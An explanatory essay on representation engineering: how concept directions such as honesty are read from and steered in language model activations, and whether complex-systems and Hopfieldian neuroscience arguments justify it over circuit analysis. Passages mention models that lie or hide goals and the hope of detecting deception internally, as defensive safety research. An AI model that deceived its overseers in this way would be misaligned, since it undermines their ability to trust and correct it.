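# Representation engineering and complex-systems thinking about AI

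## What is representation engineering, and why is it tied to complex systems?

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for finding human concepts, such as honesty or fear, in the internal activity of a large language model, and for changing what the model writes by altering that activity. Zou, Phan and colleagues named the approach in *Representation Engineering* (October 2023). They contrasted it with mechanistic interpretability, then the most prominent way of studying the insides of neural networks, which works upwards from small components. They defended their approach with ideas from the study of complex systems, which have many interacting parts and collective behaviour that is hard to infer from the individual parts. They also drew on a school of neuroscience that explains thinking through the activity of whole populations of neurons. It is unclear how much the techniques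 owe to these ideas.

### Activations, layers and directions

Suppose someone asks a language model about the highest mountain in the world. An honest answer would be that it is Mount Everest, and a dishonest one would be that it is in the United States. Zou and colleagues use almost exactly this pair of answers to show a model switching between telling the truth and lying.

The model handles either answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list from that list and the lists of the tokens before it. The numbers a layer computes for a token are called the layer's activations at that token. Zou and colleagues ran many of their experiments on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Its 13-billion-parameter version has 40 layers, each of which computes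 5,120 numbers per token, so a ten-token sentence produces about two million activations. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of these activations. Training adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that govern the computation for every input, until the model predicted text well.

A list of 5,120 numbers is also a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and one can ask where in that space the honest answers lie relative to the dishonest ones. To keep the arithmetic small, imagine a layer with only two units, whose activations at the last token are (3, 1) for the honest answer and (1, 2) for the lie. Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −1), an arrow that points from the lie towards the honest answer. An arrow of this kind is a direction. To score a new activation *a* against a direction *v*, one takes the dot product, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the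 results:

*a · v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …*

The honest answer scores 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and the lie scores 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. One pair would never be enough in practice, because the two answers differ in more than honesty. One names a mountain and the other names a country. Researchers therefore collect many contrast pairs, which are inputs alike except for the concept of interest, so that the concept is the only difference that recurs across them.

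With labelled examples, researchers can also train the arrow instead of computing it by subtraction. A linear probe is a classifier that learns one weight for each activation, adds up the weighted activations, and predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is honest, based on whether the total exceeds a threshold. Probes take little compute and are much older than representation engineering. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) points out that a successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, but not that the model uses it.

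*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as an internal structure that a model uses to capture and process information about a concept. To test whether a model uses a particular direction in its activations, researchers add or subtract that direction, a procedure they call steering, and look for a change in the output. The best layer for reading a concept can differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes in sound and images as well as text, probes, which read concepts from the activations, were most accurate at layer 27, while steering had its largest effect at layer 20.

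The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a concept corresponds to a straight arrow. It holds up well in many cases and fails in some. Bereska and Gavves cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single arrow can represent, and use that circle when they calculate with dates.

### Circuits and mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is like taking apart a compiled program to try to recover its source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines the field's aim as explaining how neural networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms. Bereska and Gavves describe its fullest ambition as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

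Individual neurons proved awkward units for this work, since a single neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers now mostly speak of features, the basic units of what a network represents, and they too usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The two programmes therefore share more vocabulary than the contrast between them suggests. They differ in what they do with a direction, since circuit researchers want to know which earlier parts of the network produced it and which later parts act on it.

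A well-studied circuit in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some components detect which name is repeated, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name into the output. If researchers could explain a whole model this way, they could check it for a hidden goal or a tendency to deceive, as an engineer inspects a machine for faults, and they would know which part to repair.

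Critics of mechanistic interpretability usually object to the effort it takes. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott grant that detailed understanding would be valuable but doubt that anyone can obtain it. One of their examples is an analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one narrow skill, answering multiple-choice questions, and those components performed worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks is not a neutral judge, since he is the last-named author of the 2023 paper that proposed representation engineering as the alternative.

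### The October 2023 paper

That paper has 21 authors from nine institutions. Eleven of them listed an affiliation with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Hendrycks directs. The first author, Andy Zou, was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and, according to Zou's 2024 summary, *Representation Engineering*, a co-founder of the Center.

The paper has two halves, reading and control. Reading means finding the direction for a concept and using it to score what the model is processing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #23*, which announced the work to a general audience, compared reading to a snapshot of what an AI is thinking in a given situation. Control means altering the representation to change the model's behaviour, either by editing activations while the model runs or by lightly retraining its weights. Zou and colleagues divide the things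 they read into concepts and functions. A concept is something a text can contain more or less of, such as truth, risk or happiness. A function is something the model does as it writes, such as lying or seeking power.

The paper covers a wide range of topics. Honesty gets the longest treatment, followed by ethics and power, where the authors look for a model's estimates of how good a situation is, how probable an event is, and how much power an action would bring. Shorter studies cover emotion, the refusal of harmful requests, social bias, the editing of stored facts, and the recitation of memorised text. In one demonstration, the authors edit a model so that it answers as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome but still places the Louvre in Paris. In another, they make a model more or less inclined to talk about dogs. This breadth was part of their argument for the method. Circuit analysis had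 taken great effort to explain a few narrow skills, while this method seemed to work, with changes of prompt, on almost any concept a safety researcher might name.

Zou and colleagues called representation engineering a top-down approach. A top-down study of honesty starts with honest and dishonest behaviour and looks for related patterns of activity across thousands of units, without first asking which neurons or connections produced them. Similarly, a physicist can relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume without following any molecule. Zou and colleagues argued that representations deserve study at their own level, as living things do in biology even though they consist of chemicals. They recommended continuing circuit research alongside top-down work. Two years later, Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted the field to spend less on mechanistic research.

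The name caught on quickly. In early 2025, Wehner and colleagues surveyed more than 130 papers and counted over 100 published in the preceding year. Researchers still divide the framework into reading and control, as in *REVEAL* (2026), but they tend to justify it differently. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) lists the linear representation hypothesis and superposition as the two theoretical foundations. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) also ties the method to the idea that concepts are directions. These are claims about the geometry of activations, and someone could believe them without having any view about complex systems.

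### Three ways a premise can bear on a method

If later researchers can explain the techniques without mentioning complexity, what did the complex-systems premises contribute? Their proponents have given several answers. Zou and colleagues write that the neuroscience "inspired" their approach. In *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, a talk given a year after the paper, Zou (2024) calls the fact that neural networks are complex systems "one of the motivating factors". Hendrycks and Hiscott go further, arguing that interpretability should proceed from the top down because AI models are complex systems, and that representation engineering is the field that does so. An inspiration, a motive and a reason are different, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. Premises can imply a method, suggest it to researchers who would otherwise have looked elsewhere, or describe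 it after the fact.

Implication is the strongest of these relations. If the premises imply the method, anyone who accepts them must also accept the method, or at least prefer it to its rivals. Researchers can test this mostly by argument, writing out the steps from "a language model is a complex system" to "subtract the activations of one prompt from those of another and use the difference", and counting the extra assumptions needed. The linear representation hypothesis looks like one of them, since Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that steering and probing may become unreliable if it is false. It also matters how many other methods the same premises would support. For example, a researcher who studied a model only through its answers would also be working from the top down, without examining activations. Experimental success is weak evidence of implication, because a direction that steers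 a model well will do so whatever reasoning led someone to try it.

Whether the complex-systems premises suggested the method depends on what these researchers would have done without them. Documents with known dates are useful evidence, especially anything the researchers wrote about complex systems before they had results to explain. Their later recollections are weaker evidence, because scientists often tidy up the story of how they reached a finding. The strongest evidence comes from other people's work. If groups with no interest in complex systems arrived at the same techniques independently, then the premises were not necessary for finding them, even if they happened to lead this particular group there. The 2023 paper credits several predecessors, including researchers who had trained classifiers to detect false statements from a model's hidden layers, and a team that had steered a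 model by adding the difference between the activations of two prompts. There would be evidence that the premises did suggest the method if one of its procedures had no such predecessor and a student of complex systems would have been more likely than others to think of it.

A false premise can suggest a good method. In 1824, Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine while treating heat as a fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones, and physicists kept his limit after they had given up the fluid theory. Likewise, even clear evidence that complex-systems thinking inspired representation engineering would not show that the complex-systems account of neural networks is right, and refuting that account would not invalidate the steering results.

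If the complex-systems premises only describe the method, then the techniques came first and the theory supplied a vocabulary for them. One could test this by checking the order of events, and by removing the passages on emergence and neuroscience from the 2023 paper to see whether any step of the procedure loses its rationale. The paper's stated purpose, to "identify and characterize the emerging area", fits this reading fairly well, since an area must already be emerging before anyone can characterise it. Description can still affect a field. A shared name helps scattered researchers find one another's work, and a contrast between top-down and bottom-up approaches lets funders choose between them. To find out whether this happened, one could look at what later researchers cite, which problems they choose, and whether any of them design an experiment differently because they think of a network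 as a complex system.

The complex-systems premises may be relevant to only some parts of representation engineering. For instance, they could have suggested honesty and power-seeking as targets but had no bearing on the use of subtraction to find them.

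## How does the argument run from complex systems to representations?

Nobody has set out the case from complexity as a single chain of reasoning. Its pieces lie in the introduction to the 2023 paper, in an appendix where Zou and colleagues compare their approach with mechanistic interpretability, and in the essay that Hendrycks and Hiscott published in AI Frontiers in May 2025. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

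1. Deep neural networks are complex systems.
2. People cannot usefully explain or control a complex system by starting from its parts.
3. They should study it at the level where general rules hold.
4. In a neural network, that is the level of representations.

Hendrycks defended the first two premises in 2022, the year before the paper, though mostly to make a point about how to organise AI safety research.

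### Are neural networks complex systems?

Hendrycks and Hiscott state that today's AI models are complex systems, meaning systems with huge numbers of components and of weak, nonlinear connections between them. A connection is nonlinear if doubling the input does not double the output. Zou and colleagues mention deep learning systems in passing, in their appendix, as an example of complex systems. *Complex Systems*, a textbook chapter by Hendrycks (2024), also describes the societies in which AI systems operate as complex systems.

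The argument rests on features that neural networks share with brains, economies and ant colonies. A network's functions are spread over many units, and its internal structure forms during training without anyone writing it. Larger models also gain unplanned abilities that smaller ones lacked. Other supposed similarities, such as feedback loops, are weaker. The loops that proponents cite, such as a system learning by playing against itself, occur in training or deployment. When a language model processes a token, activations pass through its layers once, in one direction.

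Networks are also far easier to inspect than most complex systems. A researcher with a model's weights can record every activation, repeat a run exactly, and delete any unit to see what changes, whereas an economist cannot rerun a financial crisis with one bank removed. Networks are still complex, and researchers have had full access to many models for years without being able to explain them. But some of the difficulty of studying economies or brains comes from poor access, a problem that researchers with a model's weights don't have.

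How much the premise proves depends on how "complex system" is defined. If it means a system with many parts that interact nonlinearly, then networks clearly qualify, but so do living cells, and biologists have learned a great deal about cells by studying their molecules. Some descriptions also include resistance to analysis. Hendrycks, for example, writes that complex systems defy methods that examine components in isolation. On that definition, anyone who calls a network complex has already assumed much of what the second premise is meant to establish. Circuit researchers could also object to the words "in isolation", since a circuit includes the connections between components as well as the components themselves.

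### Can the parts explain the whole?

The appendix contains a quick argument that they cannot. According to Zou and colleagues, excessive reductionism makes it hard to capture emergent phenomena, because these are "by definition, phenomena not found in their parts". However, a property can be missing from every part and still follow from what the parts do together. No molecule in a gas has a pressure. Yet physicists derive the pressure *P* of an ideal gas from the motion of its molecules:

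*P = N m ⟨v²⟩ / 3V*

Here *N* is the number of molecules, *m* the mass of each, ⟨v²⟩ their average squared speed and *V* the volume of the container. Even if honesty is not found in any single neuron of a language model, the neurons and their connections may still explain it.

The introduction to the 2023 paper relies on the physicist Philip Anderson. His *More Is Different* (1972) separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is reductionism, the claim that everything obeys the same simple laws, which Anderson wrote that he "fully" accepted. The second, which he called the constructionist hypothesis, is that someone who knew those laws could use them to rebuild the universe. Anderson thought this failed because of scale and complexity, and that each new level of organisation needs new concepts.

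Anderson's first example is ammonia, a molecule of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms that chemists describe as a pyramid. Quantum mechanics implies that no unchanging state of the molecule can be lopsided like this, and the nitrogen slips back and forth through the hydrogens about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule built around the heavier phosphorus atom flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so for practical purposes it is lopsided even though the laws governing it are symmetrical. Anderson challenged readers to predict ammonia's behaviour from the fundamental laws without first picturing the pyramid. He added that physicists had all the laws needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

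Zou and colleagues cite this essay for the view that complex phenomena "cannot simply be explained from the bottom-up", but it supports them less than the citation suggests. Anderson criticises the attempt to predict what large systems will do from the laws alone. Circuit researchers instead start with a trained model that already completes a sentence with "Mary" and take it apart to find out how it does so. Anderson called this direction of work analysis and expected it to be "fruitful in all kinds of ways", while he expected the reverse, synthesis, to be "all but impossible". One of his examples of fruitful analysis is the reduction of genetics to biochemistry. Anderson (1991) later called the essay an early manifesto for a movement towards "developing complexity out of simplicity", which does not read like a warning against working upwards.

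The ammonia example still gives the top-down view some support, because quantum mechanics became useful for this problem only once someone had the chemist's concept of the pyramid. Likewise, a researcher who traced connections between neurons without any idea of what the model was doing would probably learn little. But circuit researchers choose a behaviour to explain before they look for its circuit.

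The premise also varies in strength within the 2023 paper. In the main text, Zou and colleagues think it unlikely that circuits can fully explain neural networks "even in principle", mainly because networks often keep working after researchers remove whole layers. In the appendix, they grant that one could in principle derive representations from the interactions of neurons, and object only that this may not be useful. Both statements can be true, since circuits are only one way to explain a network by its parts. But then the doubts about circuits don't apply to all explanations of that kind.

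The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1998) distinguishes two kinds of antireductionism. According to the epistemological kind, finite minds could not grasp the lowest-level explanation of many complex phenomena even if they knew all the laws, whereas according to the ontological kind, no such explanation exists. Nagel regards it as uncontroversial that some sciences will always need their own, more manageable descriptions. The argument for representation engineering needs only the epistemological kind, which is weaker and easier to defend. The argument then becomes a claim about what researchers can manage, which better tools could change.

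### The compression argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a further reason to think that people cannot explain an advanced model from its parts. Its weights fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough to hold in mind would be perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the model would have to be compressed by a factor of more than a billion. If anyone could do this, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who observed that if simple rules could pick out a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. A short explanation would also leave out the rare situations that no simple rule covers, where a system's response often matters most for safety.

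One weak point is the demand that an explanation fit in a paragraph. No engineer holds the complete design of an airliner in mind, yet engineers can find and repair faults because they can look up the part they need. The size of the weights file is also a poor guide to how much there is to explain. In *Plectics*, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann (1996) measures a thing's "effective complexity" by the length of a brief description of its regularities. A long string of random digits takes up a lot of storage but has no regularities to describe. Much of what a language model stores is presumably facts about the world, and an account of how the model comes to lie could leave out most of them, though it might still be very long.

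The argument also counts against short top-down summaries. At one layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a direction for honesty consists of 5,120 numbers, which take up about 10 kilobytes at two bytes each, while the model's weights take up roughly 26 gigabytes. Applying the direction to an activation reduces the activation's 5,120 numbers to a single score. Combining many contrast pairs loses even more edge cases, because it discards whatever is peculiar to any one pair.

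One reply is that nobody claims a direction explains the whole model. A direction tracks one property, and researchers can measure how often it does so incorrectly. This seems right to me, but a circuit researcher who has explained one skill can also limit the claim to that skill and measure how often the explanation fails.

 What the compression argument does count against is the hope for an explanation that is both complete and short.

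### Leveson and the control of complex systems

The second premise concerns control as well as explanation. Zou and colleagues argue that changes to low-level mechanisms often have diffuse and unexpected effects on the rest of a system, so safety engineers commonly work from the top down. They cite *Engineering a Safer World*, a book by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in support.

Leveson argues that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because of how the components interact. Older safety analysis treated an accident as a chain of events that began with something breaking. For example, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, and investigators thought the most likely cause was a jolt from the landing legs as they unfolded, which the sensors registered and the software treated as touchdown, shutting off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground.

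Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a crash. They turn these into constraints on the whole system, such as requiring the engines to run until the craft has landed. Next they map whatever enforces each constraint, including software, operators, managers and regulators, and the commands each gives and feedback each receives. Finally, they ask how each command could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, too early, too late, or applied for too long or too short a time. *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, also contrasts blaming single components with modelling their interactions at several levels of abstraction.

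This method is also top-down, but in a different sense from representation engineering. Leveson's analysts start with the whole system and work down to specific requirements for its components. For this they need to know which signals each part sends to the others, and a map of these signals looks more like a circuit than a direction in activation space. Many of the controls they recommend, such as regulation and a good safety culture, are also outside the machine.

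The warning about diffuse effects also applies to steering. Adding a direction to a model's activations is an intervention in a complex system, and *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, from Hendrycks's textbook, warns that such interventions often have unintended side effects and advises readers to expect trial and error. Someone who steers a model toward honesty can check whether honesty increased and what else changed, but someone who edits a circuit can make the same kind of check.

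### Which level has the general rules?

For the third premise, the 2023 paper cites Gell-Mann, who proposed quarks and later helped found the Santa Fe Institute to study complex systems. Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute the advice to "operate at the level of most invariances" to his book *The Quark and the Jaguar*. This is the level at which the most stays the same as details vary. They write that he also recommends looking for rules that apply at that level, and their wording is very close to the 2023 paper's paraphrase of the book.

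Gell-Mann thought each level had laws worth finding. *Murray Gell-Mann on Complexity (2)* (Murphy, 2019) quotes passages from his book in which he describes how chemists learned from experience to predict reactions using ideas about chemical bonds. Theoretical chemists try to derive these ideas from quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and charged particles. They succeed fully only in the simplest cases, although they can handle a growing number of problems. Gell-Mann wanted scientists to study chemistry at its own level and also to build "staircases" between the levels, working from both ends.

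In *Plectics*, Gell-Mann explains that the staircase from below consists of mechanisms and the one from above of empirical laws. His example of work from above is Darwin, who discovered natural selection without knowing about genes. Gell-Mann doubted that the California Institute of Technology, where he had taught, would have hired Darwin, because it cared so much about mechanisms. He thought scientists neglected the top of the staircase, but he didn't want them to abandon the bottom.

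One of Gell-Mann's reasons for studying higher levels does not carry over to neural networks. He held that nobody can derive biology from physics without a vast amount of added information about "frozen accidents", chance events with lasting consequences. For example, life on Earth uses right-handed forms of some molecules, and he thought this might be an accident that every later organism inherited. A trained network also has frozen accidents, left by its random starting weights and by the order and content of its training data, but the weights record all their effects on its computation. A researcher who has the weights therefore has all the information needed to work out what the network will do, and lacks only a way to make sense of that information.

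Weather forecasting shows that the third premise settles little. Hendrycks and Hiscott correctly point out that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, but conventional forecasting still builds the whole from parts. A computer divides the atmosphere into cells, often several kilometres across, which are much larger than molecules but much smaller than a storm. It then calculates from physical laws how air, heat and moisture move between neighbouring cells, repeating this in short time steps until storms and fronts appear in the results.

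A good reply is that the equations for moving air came from the study of fluids in bulk, before most physicists accepted that molecules existed, so the forecasters' starting point was itself a discovery about a higher level. Weather agencies have also begun to use neural networks that learn from past weather and skip most of the explicit physics. Even so, the weather example supports working at a convenient level but doesn't show how high that level should be. Physicists often make progress by finding a middle scale at which a system divides into modules, then connecting that scale to the ones above and below. In a language model, features and circuits could be that middle scale.

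### Why representations?

The fourth premise needs the most outside support, because nothing in Anderson, Gell-Mann or Leveson identifies representations as the right level for studying a network. Zou and colleagues argue by analogy that one could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a computer program from its assembly code (the low-level instructions a processor carries out), but that doing so is not always useful. Their comparison with biology and chemistry echoes Anderson, who denied in 1972 that biology is applied chemistry.

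The analogy with programs supports both sides, because mechanistic researchers also hope to get from assembly code to source code, which is a higher-level description. If the aim is to find general rules, scaling laws are strong competitors to representations. They relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training, and they hold across many models without referring to internal structure. By contrast, a direction for honesty is specific to one model, so researchers generally have to find it again for the next.

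Zou and colleagues focus on representations because they suit the purposes of AI safety. A model's answers alone may not reveal that it is lying, scaling laws don't describe lying, and individual neurons are too small to match a concept like honesty. Representations are internal, so they might expose a lie that the output conceals, and they are large enough to correspond to the things people worry about. This is a sensible reason for choosing them, but it doesn't depend on complex-systems thinking. Zou and colleagues turn to neuroscience for evidence that networks use representations to do their work.

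### Both kinds of research, or mostly one?

Even if all four premises are true, they support adding top-down research more clearly than they support cutting bottom-up research. Zou and colleagues asked for both kinds of research in 2023, and their appendix uses Gell-Mann's staircase metaphor to argue for this. When Hendrycks and Hiscott called for less mechanistic work in 2025, they also wanted the field to plan as if that work would not succeed.

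To get from one position to the other, they need a further premise about results, so they argue that mechanistic interpretability has returned almost nothing for the money and talent spent on it. The general theory of complex systems cannot settle whether that is true. In 2022 Hendrycks even concluded from the theory that AI safety should pursue many lines of research, because nobody can tell in advance which will matter. That reasoning could still support cuts to mechanistic work if it has taken too large a share of resources, but that depends on how much it receives and what it has achieved.

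## What is the Hopfieldian view of the brain, and does it carry over to neural networks?

The neuroscience behind representation engineering comes mainly from a 2021 article in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* by the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer. They described two ways of explaining how brains produce thought. They named one after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by following signals from one nerve cell to the next, and the other after John Hopfield, a physicist who showed in 1982 that a network of simple units could compute collectively. Zou and colleagues matched mechanistic interpretability to the Sherringtonian view and their own approach to the Hopfieldian one.

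### Connections and spaces

On the Sherringtonian view, an animal makes a decision because particular neurons transform signals and pass them to other particular neurons, while on the Hopfieldian view, it does so because the activity of a whole population of neurons moves through a space. This space has an axis for each neuron's firing rate, and is the same kind of space as that of a language model's activations. As the firing rates change, the population's position traces a trajectory. The points it visits often lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Neuroscientists call this surface a neural manifold.

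An attractor is a state towards which nearby states move, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Hopfield's network stored each memory as an attractor. A fragment of a memory put the network in the right bowl, and repeated updating carried it to the complete memory. Zou and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the Hopfieldian view with Hopfield networks. The view is broader, but Barack and Krakauer do describe representations as basins of attraction, the bowls in this analogy.

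They compare the two views at two levels of analysis taken from the vision scientist David Marr. The algorithmic level covers the variables a system tracks and the operations it performs on them. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those operations.

| | Sherringtonian view | Hopfieldian view |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Nodes transform signals and send them along specific connections | The system moves through a representational space or transforms one space into another |
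| Implementation | Particular neurons, circuits and pathways | The combined activity of populations of neurons |

Both sides accept that brains contain neurons, connections and populations, but they disagree about which should come first in an explanation. Suppose a ball breaks a window. The speed of the ball and the brittleness of the glass explain the break directly, so they are first-level explainers. The throw, which explains the speed, and the arrangement of molecules, which explains the brittleness, are second-level explainers. Barack and Krakauer insist that a second-level explainer does not become first-level just because it explains a first-level one. For Hopfieldians, the brain's wiring is second-level, like the arrangement of molecules in the glass, because it explains why a population has the space it has, and that space explains the thought.

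This is why they reject the common summary of the debate as single neurons against populations. The two sides disagree about whether explaining a thought requires knowing which neuron connects to which. A Sherringtonian can accept that a thousand neurons together encode the direction of a movement, as long as the explanation rests on the connections among them, and a Hopfieldian can accept that one unusually influential neuron sometimes drives a whole population.

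### Two experiments on monkeys

Barack and Krakauer illustrate the Sherringtonian view with research on how monkeys judge motion. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift in the same direction while the rest move at random, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in a visual area called MT respond to motion in the directions they prefer. Neurons in another area, LIP, receive the difference between the signals for right and left and add it up over time. For a neuron that favours the right-hand target, the total after *t* moments is roughly:

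*E(t) = (R₁ − L₁) + (R₂ − L₂) + … + (Rₜ − Lₜ)*

Here *R* and *L* are the strengths of the two signals at each moment. When *E* reaches a threshold, the monkey looks right. Identified neurons have a specific role at every step of this explanation, much as they do in an account of a reflex.

Other neuroscientists have since challenged this explanation. Many individual LIP neurons do not show the steady rise in activity that the model predicts, although their combined activity does. In a similar task, researchers found the accumulating evidence in the prefrontal cortex by projecting the activity of many neurons onto a few axes that corresponded to features of the task. Barack and Krakauer therefore think that the standard example of a Sherringtonian explanation may work better as a Hopfieldian one.

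Their main Hopfieldian example is a memory task. A monkey saw two pictures in sequence, with a delay after each. In some trials it then saw a second pair and had to report whether the pair matched the first. In others it had to pick out the original two pictures, in order, from a set of three. The researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex and estimated the dimensionality of their activity, meaning the number of independent ways it varied. To do this, they divided the task conditions into two groups in every possible way and counted how many of these divisions a linear classifier could learn from the activity. Each doubling of the count corresponds to roughly one more dimension.

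Dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made mistakes. A simple case shows why extra dimensions help. Suppose one neuron signals whether *a* is true and another whether *b* is true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The brain has to pick out the cases in which exactly one of them is true, which are (1, 0) and (0, 1). No straight line on a sheet of paper separates those two points from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Now add a third neuron that fires only when both are true, so that its activity is *ab*. The weighted sum

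*a + b − 2ab*

equals 1 in exactly the cases wanted and 0 in the others. Neuroscientists say that the third neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because its response to one variable depends on another. When the researchers left this kind of selectivity out of the analysis, the difference between correct and mistaken trials disappeared.

Barack and Krakauer argue that a Sherringtonian cannot use dimensionality as a first-level explainer, because it is a property of the whole population. A Sherringtonian could reply that the result does not explain why the mixed responses weakened on some trials, and that connections between neurons might. The researchers also recorded the monkeys' neurons without changing their activity, so the result links lower dimensionality to mistakes but does not prove that it caused them.

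A third example, from research on movement, makes more use of trajectories. Before a monkey reaches for a target, the activity of its premotor cortex follows a path to a particular region of the space, and similar reaches have similar paths. The end of this path sets the starting point for a second system that produces the movement. On this account, planning means bringing the activity to the right starting point. Researchers can recover much the same path from different samples of neurons, which Barack and Krakauer take as evidence that no particular set of neurons is essential to the explanation.

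### What a Hopfieldian account must supply

Barack and Krakauer define representation more strictly than most neuroscientists, who count any signal that carries information and guides behaviour. Under the stricter definition, a representation must also have content, meaning that it is about something, and that content must be able to be wrong. It must be able to occur without its usual cause and to combine systematically with other representations. Finally, the system must produce the representation and use it to generate behaviour.

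They apply this standard to vision. When a monkey or a person looks at a picture of an aeroplane, neurons in the inferotemporal cortex respond in a way that reveals the picture's category, so their activity carries information about aeroplanes. To show that it represents aeroplanes in the stronger sense, researchers would need to find the same pattern when someone plans a trip, imagines the flight or describes a past holiday. Otherwise the pattern could be just a reaction to the picture, like a reflex.

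They also argue against the Sherringtonian view from the content of thoughts. A person may wave in the same way to greet a friend or to call for help. If single nodes carry the content, each reason for waving needs its own circuit, and the number of circuits grows rapidly. A thought such as "snow is white" raises a further problem. It is implausible that one neuron represents the whole thought, but if one neuron represents "snow" and another represents "white", nothing represents their combination.

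A full Hopfieldian explanation would therefore have to supply four things:

1. A space of population activity, with dimensions that researchers can connect to what the system is doing.
2. Representations in that space that have content, can be wrong, can occur without their usual cause, can combine, and affect what the system does.
3. A description of computation as movement through the space, or as a transformation from one space to another, in terms such as attractors and trajectories.
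4. An explanation of behaviour, including mistakes, that depends on the shape of the space or the path through it and does not require the details of the wiring.

Finding a direction for honesty gives at most part of a Hopfieldian account. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly analysed subspaces and left trajectories, manifolds and state spaces to future work.

Barack and Krakauer concede that nobody has a satisfactory theory of what operation a trajectory performs on a representation, and that describing the equations of its motion is not enough. They still think their view covers more systems than the rival circuit view, because anyone can redescribe a circuit as a path through a space, while some systems might have no useful description as a circuit. This ease of redescription is also a weakness, because any set of changing numbers traces a path through some space, including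 the temperatures in a row of ovens. The path explains something only if its shape lets researchers predict what they otherwise could not.

### Replies from neuroscientists

An obvious objection to the Hopfieldian view is that some neurons have very clear jobs. Grid cells, for example, fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations, and seem to help it track where it is. Brains also have elaborate, specific wiring between regions, which would be odd if connections mattered little. Barack and Krakauer reply that training a population of neurons to track location can produce grid cells as a by-product, and that wiring belongs to a second level of explanation. They also allow that Sherringtonian explanations may suit reflexes, sense organs and older parts of the brain.

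In *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) argue that the manifold and circuit approaches are "inseparable". Their best evidence comes from the fruit fly. They reject the extreme version of the population view, which they attribute to Barack and Krakauer, that explaining thought through circuits is unnecessary and perhaps impossible.

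A fly needs to know which way it is facing. Its heading is an angle, and angles form a circle, so the natural manifold for this variable is a ring. The neurons that track heading also lie in a ring, and a small bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns. Theorists had worked out a circuit that could produce this behaviour more than 20 years before anyone could check it. In their circuit, neighbouring cells excite one another to keep the bump going, and broad inhibition prevents a second bump. Two other groups of cells push the bump left or right when the animal turns. Researchers later mapped the fly's neurons with electron microscopes and found cells wired to push the bump in this way. When researchers used light to create an artificial bump, the existing one disappeared, as the theory predicted.

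Researchers could not have inferred the circuit from the ring alone. Mice also have a ring manifold for heading, but nobody has found their cells arranged in a ring, and in models, different patterns of excitation and inhibition can produce nearly the same activity. Barack and Krakauer could cite this in support of their view, since the same space appears with different wiring. Langdon and colleagues see it as a reason to measure the wiring, because circuits with similar activity in normal conditions may respond differently when an experimenter disturbs them.

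In the cortex, where single neurons respond to mixtures of variables, they suggest looking for a different kind of circuit. Let *J* be the table of connection strengths in a network, with *Jᵢⱼ* the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. In the simplest case, two patterns of activity, *m* and *n*, determine every entry:

*Jᵢⱼ = mᵢ nⱼ*

If the current activity is *r*, the connections then produce the input

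*J r = m (n · r)*

The connections take the dot product of the activity with *n*, which measures how much of the pattern *n* is present, and add that amount of the pattern *m*. With *n* = (2, −1), *m* = (1, 1) and activity (3, 1), the dot product is 5 and the connections add (5, 5). All four connections contribute, so someone who traced them one at a time could easily miss the rule. The rule is still a circuit in a recognisable sense, because one pattern causes another. Larger networks can combine several such rules, and Langdon and colleagues call the small circuit behind them a latent circuit. They caution that brains may not work this way and that low-dimensional activity might also arise from connections with no such structure.

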